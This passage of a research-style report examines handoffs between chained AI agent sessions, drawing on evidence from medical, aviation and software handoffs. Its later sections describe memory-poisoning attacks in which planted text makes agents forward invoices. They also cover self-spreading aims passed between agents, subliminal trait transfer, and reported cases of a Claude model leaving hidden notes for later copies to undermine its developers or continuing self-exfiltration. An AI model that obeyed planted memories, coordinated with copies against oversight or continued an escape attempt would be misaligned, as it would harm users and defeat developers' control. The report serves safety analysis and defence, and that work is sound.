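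Adding a person after the classifier would have helped little in that experiment. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught 5% of what the classifier missed but 13.6% of all the commands, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might pay closer attention than one reviewing dozens of routine requests, but the experiment did not test this.

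Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a dangerous action. Anthropic found that the classifier caught fewer real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the output of its tools. In a chain of sessions, a human reviewer could similarly look at the changes before reading the handoff note.

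The classifier also checks work when one agent delegates it to another and when the results come back. The second agent treats the first one's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the user never requested can look authorised. The agent in session 42 could make the same mistake with a note from session 41. A checking model that compares the note with the user's original instructions might catch this before session 42 begins.

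In ordinary code review, AI reviewers have not clearly reduced people's workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. Changes from human accounts merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, but changes from automated accounts merged more slowly. The speed advantage shrank as changes got larger. The study is only a rough guide to AI-written work, because most of the automated accounts were rule-based bots, not AI agents, and maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool.

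Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Most of the developers who used it still thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). They could be right and still struggle to keep up if the time saved on each review goes into reviewing more changes.

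### Asking for work that is easier to check

Agents can also do some of the reviewer's work in advance. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani recommends having them supply passing tests or screenshots so that people can focus on matters of judgement. He also suggests reviewing several agents' work in one sitting to reduce the time lost switching between projects. In a chain, though, batching delays review of the first handoffs until the last one arrives.

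Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated moving checks from reviewers to authors among the most helpful strategies, for instance by having authors review their own changes with AI before submitting them. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how much reviewing time the strategies saved or how many errors they let through.

Smaller changes should also be easier to check. In the same survey, 47% of respondents said that changes were too large to review comfortably at least half the time. But each extra handoff adds the fixed review time shown in the table above. If recalling the project takes 10 minutes, splitting a five-hour session into five one-hour sessions raises the total review time from 20 minutes to an hour.

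A program can run tests without any human time, which would spare the reviewer from reading work that plainly fails. But the maintainers in METR's study saw only fixes that had already passed their tests, and about half of those still weren't good enough to merge.

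## Shift changes in medicine, aviation and software teams

Hospitals, airlines and software companies passed unfinished work from person to person long before anyone chained AI agents together, and they have kept records of what went wrong. Those records can be misleading because long or difficult jobs are more likely to run past the end of a shift, so jobs with a handoff may turn out worse because they were harder to begin with. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning handoffs at random. Medicine has both randomised trials and studies based on records, and their results often conflict.

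### A new anaesthetist during the operation

During a long operation, one anaesthetist may hand the patient off to another and go home. Jones and colleagues (2018) studied the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, 1.9% of whom had a complete handoff like this. Within 30 days, 44% of the patients who were handed off had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the rest. Adjusting for known differences between the groups reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, which covers 102,156 heart surgery patients in the same province, also links handoffs to more deaths within 30 days and within a year.

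Meersch and colleagues (2022) then ran a randomised trial with 1,817 patients in Germany and found no harm from handoffs. In the handoff group, 30% of patients died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 33% of those who kept the same anaesthetist. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes to 1.9 points more, so an increase as large as the one in Ontario is very unlikely for patients like these.

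Difficult operations probably caused some of the harm that the observational studies attributed to handoffs. In *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium*, a study of 700 elderly patients, those whose anaesthetist changed had longer and more complex surgery and lost more blood. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* reports more complications after handoffs, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the patients' other illnesses, the length of the operation, and whether it took place in the evening or at a weekend. Jones and colleagues also adjusted for many such differences, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. An operation that starts to go badly runs late, which makes a handoff more likely.

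The trial has limits too. Anaesthetists who know they are in a trial may hand over more carefully than usual, and a rested replacement may make up for some of the lost information. This is also about the easiest kind of handoff, because only one member of the team changes. The surgeon and nurses stay in the room, and the monitors still show the patient's condition.

Developers who study their own chains will face the same problem as the Ontario researchers. Hard projects take more sessions, so projects with more handoffs will fail more often even if the handoffs do no damage.

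### Longer shifts or more handoffs

A hospital can have its junior doctors work for 24 hours or more at a stretch, or use shorter shifts with more handoffs. An early randomised trial by Landrigan and colleagues favoured shorter shifts. First-year doctors in intensive care on traditional long shifts slept 5.8 hours less a week and made serious errors 35.9% more often than those on shorter shifts, according to *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*.

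A survey of 2,737 first-year doctors, *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, found a similar pattern. In months with one to four shifts of at least 24 hours, the odds that a doctor reported a significant error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high as in months without any. With five or more such shifts, they were 7.5 times as high. The survey compared different months for the same doctor, which removes differences between people. But the doctors knew how long they had worked when they decided whether fatigue was to blame, so the figures may well be too high.

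Three larger trials followed. FIRST, in surgery, and iCOMPARE, in internal medicine, randomly assigned whole training programmes to either standard shift limits or a flexible policy that allowed longer shifts. ROSTERS, in children's intensive care, compared shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of at most 16 hours.

| Trial | Outcome | Shorter shifts, more handoffs | Longer shifts, fewer handoffs |
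|---|---|---|---|
| Landrigan and colleagues (2004) | Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 100.1 | 136.0 |
| FIRST (2016) | Death or serious complication | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| iCOMPARE (2019) | Death within 30 days | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| ROSTERS (2020) | Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 97.1 | 79.0 |

FIRST and iCOMPARE found almost no difference for patients. In FIRST, surgeons under the flexible policy were less likely to report handing off a patient with an active problem (32%, compared with 46%), but their patients did no better. These trials can't isolate the harm from a handoff, because each measures the net effect of losing less information and having more tired doctors. If both effects are large, they can cancel out.

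ROSTERS is harder to explain, because Landrigan also led it and it found the opposite of his earlier study. The most likely reason is workload. Doctors on the shorter shifts looked after an average of 8.8 patients each, compared with 6.7 for those on the longer shifts. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. The results also varied among the six hospital units, with errors rising under the shorter shifts at three, staying about the same at two and falling at one.

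The shorter shifts probably caused the extra workload, because covering a day with more shifts gives each doctor more work unless the hospital hires more doctors. So the adjusted result estimates what shorter shifts would do with enough staff, and the raw result shows what happened without enough. Similarly, if shorter agent sessions leave reviewers less time for each handoff, a developer could blame the extra errors on short sessions when the cause is a shortage of reviewers.

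### A standard form for handoffs

The best-known attempt to improve medical handoffs is I-PASS, named for the five things each handoff should include. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* lists them as illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over restates the main points so that the doctor handing off can correct any mistakes.

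Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced the I-PASS handoff method, along with training, in nine hospital training programmes and compared 10,740 admissions before and after. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. The study was not randomised, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed. But the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. Spoken handoffs took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

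A later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eighteen months after the programme began, eight of the nine handoff elements measured had improved, but readmissions and urinary infections had not changed significantly. The study may have been too small to detect a change in such events, or the details previously missing may rarely have affected these patients.

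Getting staff to keep using the format is also difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the programme's most evident limitation, and cites a hospital where an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. A chain can solve this problem easily, because the harness can reject any note with an empty field. The chain could also copy the last step of I-PASS by having session 42 restate the goal, the restrictions and the next task before it starts work. A reviewer or another model could then compare that statement with the original instructions. But Starmer and colleagues introduced all parts of the programme together, so their results don't show how much the restatement helped.

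### Forty-seven missing screws

On the evening of 10 September 1991, mechanics at Continental Express in Houston began replacing the de-icing strips, called boots, on the tail of a small airliner. The boots ran along the front edge of the horizontal part of the tail, about 20 feet above the ground. On each side, about 47 screws along the top and 47 along the bottom held the edge in place. The next morning, the left edge, which was missing its top row of screws, tore off in flight and the aircraft broke up, killing all 14 people on board.

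The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Structural Breakup, Britt Airways, Inc. dba Continental Express Flight 2574* (1991) reconstructs the shift change almost minute by minute. An inspector on the evening shift was helping two mechanics with the right boot. He removed the top screws on the right, then walked across the tail and removed those on the left. He left the screws in a bag on the lift. The bottom screws still held the left edge in place, and nobody on the ground could see the empty holes.

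The night shift had several ways to find out, and all of them failed:

- **The work cards.** The job belonged to the night shift, and the evening supervisor had started it early to help. Since the cards were in the night shift's package, he didn't give them to his mechanics, and nobody recorded the unfinished work on them.
- **The inspectors' form.** The night inspector arrived early and read the form before the evening inspector had filled it in. The entry, when it came, said only that he had helped remove the boots, and didn't mention the screws.
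- **The supervisors.** The evening shift had two, and the night supervisor asked the one who was not in charge of this aircraft whether work had started on the left side. He looked up at the tail and said no. The night shift put off the left boot to another evening and planned to return the new one to the stores.
- **The mechanics.** One of the evening mechanics reported to the same wrong supervisor, who sent him to tell a night mechanic. That mechanic was not assigned to the aircraft. He passed the message to a colleague, who later did not remember receiving it.

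Workers then moved the aircraft outside, where it stood in the dark with no direct lighting. A night inspector climbed onto the tail to help with the right side and did not notice the empty holes on the left. The work card marked the job as needing a special inspection, but the inspector who signed it off believed it didn't and only walked around the tail.

The aircraft flew to Laredo that morning without incident, at no more than 216 knots. On the way back it reached 260 knots, which was within its limits. The force on the tail had been at least 30% lower during the first flight. A faulty program can similarly pass its tests if they never create the conditions in which the fault matters.

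The airline already had adequate rules. Its manual required spoken briefings, completed forms and notes about unfinished work on the cards. The NTSB names several people who could each most likely have prevented the accident by following these rules. The safeguards could all fail together because they were not independent. Starting another shift's job early meant the work cards were not used, and because there were two supervisors in the hangar, both questions and answers went to the wrong man.

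The investigators recommended clearer rules about which jobs need a special inspection, and a study of how to tell pilots about recent maintenance. They also wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, to watch hangar work more often. After the accident, a government inspection team had praised the airline's internal checks and found no fault with its shift handoffs. The FAA published guidance in 2000 on training maintenance staff to communicate and work as a team, according to its *Embraer EMB-120RT*.

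The problem continued at the airline after the investigation. Fifteen months after the crash, another of its aircraft of the same type took off with 14 screws missing from part of the wing. A mechanic had not put them back, and an inspector had not noticed. John Lauber, a member of the investigating board, had already argued in a dissent that senior managers helped cause the crash by letting staff routinely depart from the rules.

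### Taking over a radar screen

When the aircraft broke up, the controllers responsible for it were also changing over. Two were briefing a third, and all three noticed the aircraft's signal disappear. The NTSB found no fault with their work. All three were at the screen because, in air traffic control, the outgoing controller stays until the new one has taken over.

The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) sets out how one air traffic controller takes over from another. The incoming controller first reads the status display, watches the traffic and listens to the radio, then tells the outgoing controller that the briefing can begin. The outgoing controller explains anything unusual, describes the traffic and answers questions. The incoming controller then states that they have taken responsibility, and the outgoing controller notes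 the time. Finally, the outgoing controller goes through the checklist again for omissions and watches in case the new controller needs help.

Both controllers are equally responsible for making the briefing complete, so the one taking over has a duty to ask questions. Nobody at Continental Express seems to have felt that duty strongly enough. Under the procedure, controllers should also write down important changes as they happen rather than rely on memory.

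The agency has kept adding to it. The FAA's *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011) describes a revision made after several aircraft lost contact with controllers. A more recent revision, described in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes*, has controllers keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing.

*En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) argues that, besides getting a complete briefing, the new controller has to understand the plan behind the traffic. For example, the outgoing controller may intend to turn a particular aircraft within ten minutes. A new controller who knows the area well may skip learning the plan and rely on a general feel for how traffic there behaves. They can then take over without knowing that the aircraft needs to turn, even if every item on the checklist is correct. The paper calls this account an idealised model, so it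 explains how errors could arise but does not measure how often they do.

For decades, air traffic controllers made more errors in the first ten minutes after a handoff than in any later ten-minute period. An error here means letting aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. Many people blamed poor briefings. In *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, Bailey (2012) tested this with 290 errors and about 1.4 million turns on duty at six US centres in 2006. He counted how many controllers were still at work at each stage, since someone who has left can't make an error. The table shows some of his counts and the rates calculated from them.

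| Minutes since taking over | Errors | Controllers still on duty | Errors per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 1,263,945 | 3.4 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 4.3 |
| 60–70 | 26 | 510,628 | 5.1 |
| 90–100 | 4 | 160,713 | 2.5 |

More errors occurred soon after handoffs mainly because more controllers were on duty then. Bailey suggests that 14 of the 52 earliest errors might still be related to the handoff, but he calculated this from rates rounded to 0.004% and 0.003%. The unrounded counts give an estimate of only four or five, which could easily be chance.

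The finding is observational, and controllers may prefer to change over when traffic is light, which would hide some of the harm. Still, it suggests that a handoff with an overlap, a checklist and a live view of the situation can cause very little harm.

The same correction is needed when looking for damaged handoffs in a chain's logs. Every session includes the first ten minutes, but many end before the fifth hour, so a count of errors by time since the start will make the early minutes look dangerous regardless of handoff quality.

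### Software teams in different places

Software developers seldom hand over a whole job at a fixed hour, but they often depend on colleagues who work elsewhere. Herbsleb and Mockus, in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, measured the delay this causes in two departments of Lucent, a telecommunications company. Lucent tracked all its programming as change requests. In one department, requests took about 5 days when everyone involved worked at one site and 12.7 days when the work involved two or more sites. In the other, the figures were 7 and 18 days.

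The departments shared no staff or sites and built different kinds of software, so the similar ratios are unlikely to be a coincidence. A survey in one of them gives an idea of where the time went. Staff waited for information or a decision from their own site about twice a month, and from other sites about as often. Local delays averaged 0.9 days, and delays involving another site averaged 2.4 days.

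Once Herbsleb and Mockus accounted for the size of each change, how many parts of the program it touched and how many people worked on it, distance had no separate effect on how long the change took. Changes across sites were not larger or more spread out, but they involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. If working across sites forces a team to bring in more people, then holding the number of people constant hides part of the delay that distance causes.

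Splitting the work across locations did less damage to quality. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) studied the thousands of program files in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Files written across several locations had about 10% more failures in the six months after release than files written in one place, but the difference became negligible when the researchers accounted for team size. The distributed files were no simpler than the others, so managers had not kept the hard work in one place.

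Vista's development had conditions that a chain of agent sessions may lack. All the developers worked for one company and had used the same tools for years. One engineer typically made about half the changes to each file, so someone knew the history of most files. Bird and colleagues also describe a Motorola project that had teams in six countries and fewer defects than the industry average. Motorola used liaisons between sites and made each site responsible for entire parts of the product from start to finish. Assigning whole parts to each site is close to Simon's advice to divide a system where its connections are weakest.

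Putting the parts together can still be hard. In a case study by Herbsleb and Grinter, integration was the hardest part of a project split across sites, largely because informal contact between the sites had broken down.

Staff turnover may be a closer match for the end of a session, because the person who did the work is no longer there. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects* (Mockus, 2010) found that customers were more likely to report defects in a large software product after people had recently left the organisation that made it. It also found lower quality in distributed work, contrary to the Vista result. Both findings are observational. People may leave because a project is already in trouble, so their departure could be a result of its defects as well as a possible cause.

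### Handing work around the world

Some companies have tried "follow the sun" development, in which a team passes its unfinished work to a site in another time zone at the end of each day so that someone is always working on it. *An Initial Framework for Researching Follow the Sun Software* gives the theoretical saving as 50% of the project's duration with two sites and 67% with three. But Carmel, Dubinsky and Espinosa (2009) report in *Follow the sun software development* that companies rarely work this way.

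Time spent on handoffs is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose three sites each work eight hours a day and spend one of those hours on handoffs. Together they get 21 useful hours a day, compared with eight at a single site, so the project still takes 62% less time. The three sites would be slower than one only if each lost more than five hours a day. Misunderstandings are probably the greater danger, since a team can spend a full day building on a mistake while the people who could correct it are asleep.

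Software teams use follow-the-sun handoffs only for speed, and AI agents don't need them for that because one agent can work day and night. A chain of sessions run one after another therefore has the drawbacks of these handoffs without gaining any working hours.

### What carries over to AI agents

Human shift lengths are a poor guide to session lengths. A doctor's shift must end because people need sleep, whereas an agent may become less accurate as text builds up in its context, and a fresh session or a compaction removes that text at once. The trials of doctors' hours concern a trade-off between information lost at shift changes and a kind of fatigue that agents don't have, so their results can't show whether a session should last one hour or ten.

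People can still remember and answer questions about their work after a shift ends. The night mechanics could have telephoned the evening inspector, who knew where the screws were. Doctors come back the next day and may remember something they never wrote down. A new AI session has only the shared state, and each handoff in a plain chain is like replacing the surgeon, the nurses and the anaesthetist all at once in the middle of an operation. The small harm from handoffs in the German trial is therefore probably a best case for AI sessions.

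But a harness can save a much fuller record than any hospital or hangar does. Nobody recorded that the inspector had removed the left-hand screws. If an agent had done the equivalent, its log would contain every command, and a successor could search it for any change on the left side. Reloading the old session to ask it questions may also work better than phoning a tired colleague, because the session's full history is reloaded with it, though it may still give a wrong explanation of why it did something.

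A harness can also enforce steps that people skip. It can block session 42 from starting until session 41 has written its note, which prevents the mistake of reading the form too early. But it can't ensure that the note is useful, and an entry like "Helped remove the boots" would still pass. It is safer for a session to record unfinished work before it takes anything apart, ideally as a test that fails until everything is back together, like the entries in Anthropic's feature list.

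Copying makes some other checks possible. A harness could keep the outgoing session available while its successor looks at the files and asks questions, as controllers do. Bailey and colleagues say that an outgoing controller usually watches for less than 30 seconds, but a session could stay available for as long as the developer is willing to pay for the computing. A developer could also test a note by giving it to five new sessions and asking each what it would do next, whereas a hospital could not give one patient to five doctors to test a form. If the sessions gave five different answers, the note would need more work.

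A doctor who takes over a patient can bring fresh judgement and may question a diagnosis that a colleague had stopped doubting. However, a new session of the same model is likely to share its predecessor's blind spots, so using a different model would be closer to a real change of shift.

Copying could also avoid the main weakness of the human evidence. A developer could pause a session mid-job and make two copies of the work. The original session would continue on one copy with its context intact, and a fresh session would take over the other from a note. Both would start from the same point, so on average any difference in the results would come from the handoff. The test would need many repeats, because even identical runs can end differently. It should also include long jobs, because one handoff may do little harm even if fifty do a lot. Meersch and colleagues had to recruit 1,817 patients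 for a similar comparison and could observe each patient only once.

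## Notes and shared files as a way for one session to influence later ones

A harness can end a session on time and discard its context, but everything the session wrote to the shared state remains. Most of that is information about the work, but some of it may be an aim, which the next session can adopt as easily as a fact. Limiting each session therefore does not limit how long the chain can pursue an aim.

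Often one session misleads later ones by mistake. Suppose the agent in session 12 wrongly blames a crash on memory allocation and records that theory in its handoff note, and the next eight sessions look for the fault there. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) describes a similar pattern among four agents that made choices one after another in 70 test scenarios. Later agents kept to the first agent's decision because they treated its reasoning as strong confirmation. Bias still grew when the team mixed models, by an amount between those of the two single-model teams.

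Other kinds of influence raise more direct safety concerns. An outsider can plant text that an agent then saves, such as an email falsely stating that the user wants every invoice forwarded to a certain address. A model can deliberately write to later copies of itself, for instance to pass on a plan its developers would not approve. Text might also carry a trait of the model that wrote it, such as a fondness for owls, even if the model did not intend this and no reader could detect it.

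### A goal that lives in the notes

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical text-predicting model with no wants, no memory and about ten seconds of thought per call. Its owner asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. Every call starts with the same line of text, which states the goal of getting the most paperclips by tomorrow.

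The owner does not run the program, but the essay argues that if he had, one call might have noticed that the calls were badly coordinated and told the others how much time was left. Another might have stored everyone's results in a database, and later calls might have improved the program itself. Together, the calls could pursue paperclips over a much longer period than any single call can plan for. No call has to want paperclips, because the goal is in the text that each call reads and each call only has to answer its prompt well.

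A chain combines a goal in a file, a series of short runs and a harness that keeps starting them. In Carlini's compiler project, a harmless example, the agent in each session didn't need to care what happened to the compiler after that session ended. It makes sense to call such a chain a long-term agent, even if every session in it is short-sighted.

Carlsmith cites the essay when he grants that a short-sighted AI can fairly easily become a dangerous long-term optimiser. But each session's incentives still matter. A programmer can read, change or delete a goal in a file, which she cannot do with a goal in a model's weights. If she changes the file, a session with no long-term goal of its own works on the new task, whereas a model with such a goal has a reason to resist the change or pretend to accept it. A reviewer's grades can also outweigh the goal in the file. If session 41's only goal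 is a good grade for its own work, and the reviewer would mark it down for launching unauthorised copies of itself, it has no reason to launch them, even if they might produce many more paperclips.

The reply is weaker when nobody grades the sessions, because the chain then depends on habits the model picked up in training. One of those habits is finishing work someone else started. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes fictional scenarios in which the model read that it had already copied itself off the company's servers without permission, and that a file of notes recorded its progress. The model generally carried on, though it usually avoided starting such attempts itself. Anthropic saw this as too much deference to the user, here a past instance of the model. Ordinary training had barely penalised the behaviour, and much of it remained in the released model because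 specific countermeasures came very late. Anthropic did not consider it an immediate threat because it believed its security could stop a model of that ability.

So a chain could continue a project that hardly any of its sessions would have started. The scenario is weaker evidence about notes specifically, because the system prompt also explicitly told the model to continue. A session that found the same notes alongside an ordinary assignment might have ignored or reported them.

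### Why one session would help the next

A model that pursues only the reward in its current session has no incentive of its own to start a longer scheme. In a ten-session scheme, each of the first nine sessions would put in effort and risk a penalty, then end before the scheme produced any benefit. People often cooperate because they expect something in return, but a later session cannot reward an earlier one that has ended, unless it gains control of the training records and can raise the earlier session's score.

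Let c be what a session gives up by helping, B the eventual reward to a later session, p the chance that the scheme gets that far, and w the weight the session gives to another session's reward compared with its own. The session gains by helping only if

wpB > c

A model that cares only about the current session has a w of zero and never helps. If c is 1 point, B is 10, and success is certain, any w above 0.1 is enough. If nine more sessions must each cooperate, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, p falls to 39% and w must exceed about 0.26. Long schemes therefore need sessions that either care a good deal about one another or cooperate very reliably.

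Copies of a single model might be both. A model may count every copy with its weights as itself, which would put w close to 1. Even a model that didn't see its copies this way might cooperate if it reasoned that copies decide alike. In the earlier game, an agent could take 1 point or give 10 to the next day's agent. If every copy gives, each one after the first receives 10 points, compared with 1 point each if every copy takes. Although session 41 can't change what session 40 did, a model that treated its own choice as evidence of what its copies choose would expect to do better by giving. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Training that rewards each session only for its own score should also discourage it, as simple policy gradients did in that game.

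Some evidence suggests that copies of current models do not favour one another, but it comes from models judging other copies' work, not leaving things for successors. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described small tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 monitored another instance of itself and might have been inclined to overlook bad behaviour. Anthropic saw nothing concerning. When models were told that they were grading their own outputs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed effectively no preference for them, while Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest one. Another Claude model did most of the grading in the monitoring tests, so the results are not fully independent of the models being tested.

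### Text planted by outsiders

An agent may have no motive to influence later sessions, but an outsider can supply one by writing an instruction that looks as if it came from the user. If the instruction reaches the agent's memory, it can affect every session that reads it instead of just one. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a setting very like a chain. The researchers linked office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences. Each session began with an empty context plus whatever the memory system retrieved, and wrote to memory when it ended. The researchers planted one passage in one tool result, normally in the first session, and did not intervene again. They compared five memory systems and tested both plain passages and versions another AI had refined to be more effective. The table gives results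 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, plain text | Later tasks affected, refined text | Later tasks affected after a long history | Questions about that history answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 21% | 44% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 20% | 30% | 5.3% | 75% |
| Graphiti (a graph of relations) | 8% | 9% | 1.5% | 70% |
| Letta (layers of memory) | 15% | 46% | 0% | 65% |
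| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 8% | 21% | 2.6% | 64% |

In the two right-hand columns, the agent had about 48 earlier conversations in memory before it started, and its tasks came from all four areas. The planted text was therefore mixed in with far more harmless material. A low rate per task can still affect many projects. With Memora, only 5.3% of later tasks were affected, but 45% of the sequences contained at least one of them.

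The systems usually stored the planted text, and four of them kept some version of it at least 95% of the time. Graphiti did comparatively well because its searches return relations between things instead of the original passages, so later sessions saw the planted text less often.

The text also spread within memory. A session that obeyed the instruction could record what it had done in a new entry, making the action look like established practice. With refined text, 37–63% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction also received at least one entry that another session had written or rewritten after the attack. Deleting the original passage would not have removed these entries.

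In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about the user through documents, web pages and code repositories. GPT-5.5 stored them up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. Once a later conversation retrieved one, the agent took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations. Yang and colleagues' comparable figures are 29–64% for refined text and 14–24% for plain text. Their rates may be lower partly because many of the later tasks, such as booking a trip, gave the agent little occasion to forward an invoice.

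These attacks have become easier to carry out. Yang and colleagues needed only one passage for theirs. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack through web pages worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a memory system that removes duplicates would prevent.

An agent with better memory may also be easier to attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that freely writing to memory and retrieving from it helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more openings. Yang and colleagues' results fit this loosely. The two systems that remembered the earlier conversations best, A-MEM and Memora, also had the most tasks affected after a long history. But five systems are too few to establish a rule, and the recall scores come from runs with planted text, which lowered recall in three of the five.

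### What models pass on to one another

Evidence that models write to their successors on their own initiative is limited. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found instances of it leaving hidden notes for later copies of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions, though the notes probably would not have worked. The system card does not report how often this happened. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal at any cost, and that early version was unusually willing to follow harmful system prompts. Anthropic did not repeat the tests on the released model, but judged from similar scenarios that it behaved much like other deployed models.

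More is known about what happens after somebody supplies an aim. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They used an AI to breed texts that spread well, gave one to a first agent, and let it exchange messages with a second. The harness then wiped the second agent's context, so that agent had only its files when it started a new session with a third. The researchers followed some of these ideas through ten such steps.

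Some aims, including harmful ones, survived the whole way. The next agent adopted an aim 55% of the time when the text was in a file that the harness adds to the system prompt at the start of every session. The rate was 17% when the text was in another file, mostly because the agent never brought the idea up again. An earlier section recommended opening each session with the same file of instructions to keep rules in force. That file is also the most effective place to put a foreign aim, so the harness should prevent sessions from editing it.

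Resistance varied between models and did not simply rise with ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread anything, even when the text was in its own instructions, and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate experiment with six agents on a shared coding project, however, GPT-5.4 resisted an ideology of AI supremacy that took hold among Gemini 3 Flash agents. Haiku agents resisted it too, but a text about whales led many of them to drop their assignment and start a project on translating whale calls.

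Aims often changed as agents retold them. A text promoting American dominance turned into one about concern for the computer systems that the agents ran on. In one chain, arguments for AI rights faded, but a covenant survived among "minds", each waking without memory of the ones before, to treat the next one as real. A scheme across sessions would need an attitude close to this. However, the text was designed and the setting was artificial, so the result does not show that models arrive at this attitude by themselves.

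Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Agents with a task were less likely to pass an idea on, usually because the task distracted them. On a simulated social network, the same breeding method produced nothing that spread, and the researchers found no clearly successful case on Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, even against texts bred to overcome the warning.

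Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview argues that a hidden plan would be unlikely to spread far inside the company. An instance trying to recruit others would have to use code, messages or similar text, which automatic monitors and employees can read. If the plan reached hundreds of instances over a few days, someone would probably notice it. The February report made a similar argument about Opus 4.6 in sessions that use memory or compaction. It described the model as unlikely to hide complex plans in coded text, but acknowledged having no direct evidence on this point.

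That argument applies only partly to a chain. A plan can pass from one session to the next without reaching hundreds of instances, so fewer people have a chance to notice it. But a plan that needs 40 sessions has to be passed on in 40 handoffs. A reviewer who checks a random tenth of them has more than a 98% chance of seeing the plan at least once, provided she would recognise it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that the danger will grow as companies let AIs keep more from one run to the next, such as through permanent memory or continued learning.

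### Influence that no reader can see

All of this assumes that someone who looks can see the aim. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that the aim may not be visible when one model learns from another's text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything else, then train a "student" model on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction. In some cases, the student then names cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

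Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights (a method called LoRA) but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 13% with no system prompt.

Later experiments support a broader effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in a small model when all its weights were trained, and between models that differed in starting weights, data, size or design. Some of those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next word, which contain more information than finished text. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original result but finds that its strength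 depends on the trait and the task, and that one model does not show it.

Models can pass on abilities this way, as well as tastes. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model became about 17 percentage points better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student built on a different base model did not improve.

None of these experiments tests a handoff note. Each student changed because training adjusted its weights over thousands of examples, whereas session 42 reads one note and its weights stay the same. If both sessions run the same model, session 42 already has any trait in those weights, so the note adds nothing. A hidden influence would matter most if session 41 had picked up its trait from its context, as the cat-loving teachers did. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which one agent shifted the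 dispositions of others through conversation without either side noticing, so such an effect may be possible without training.

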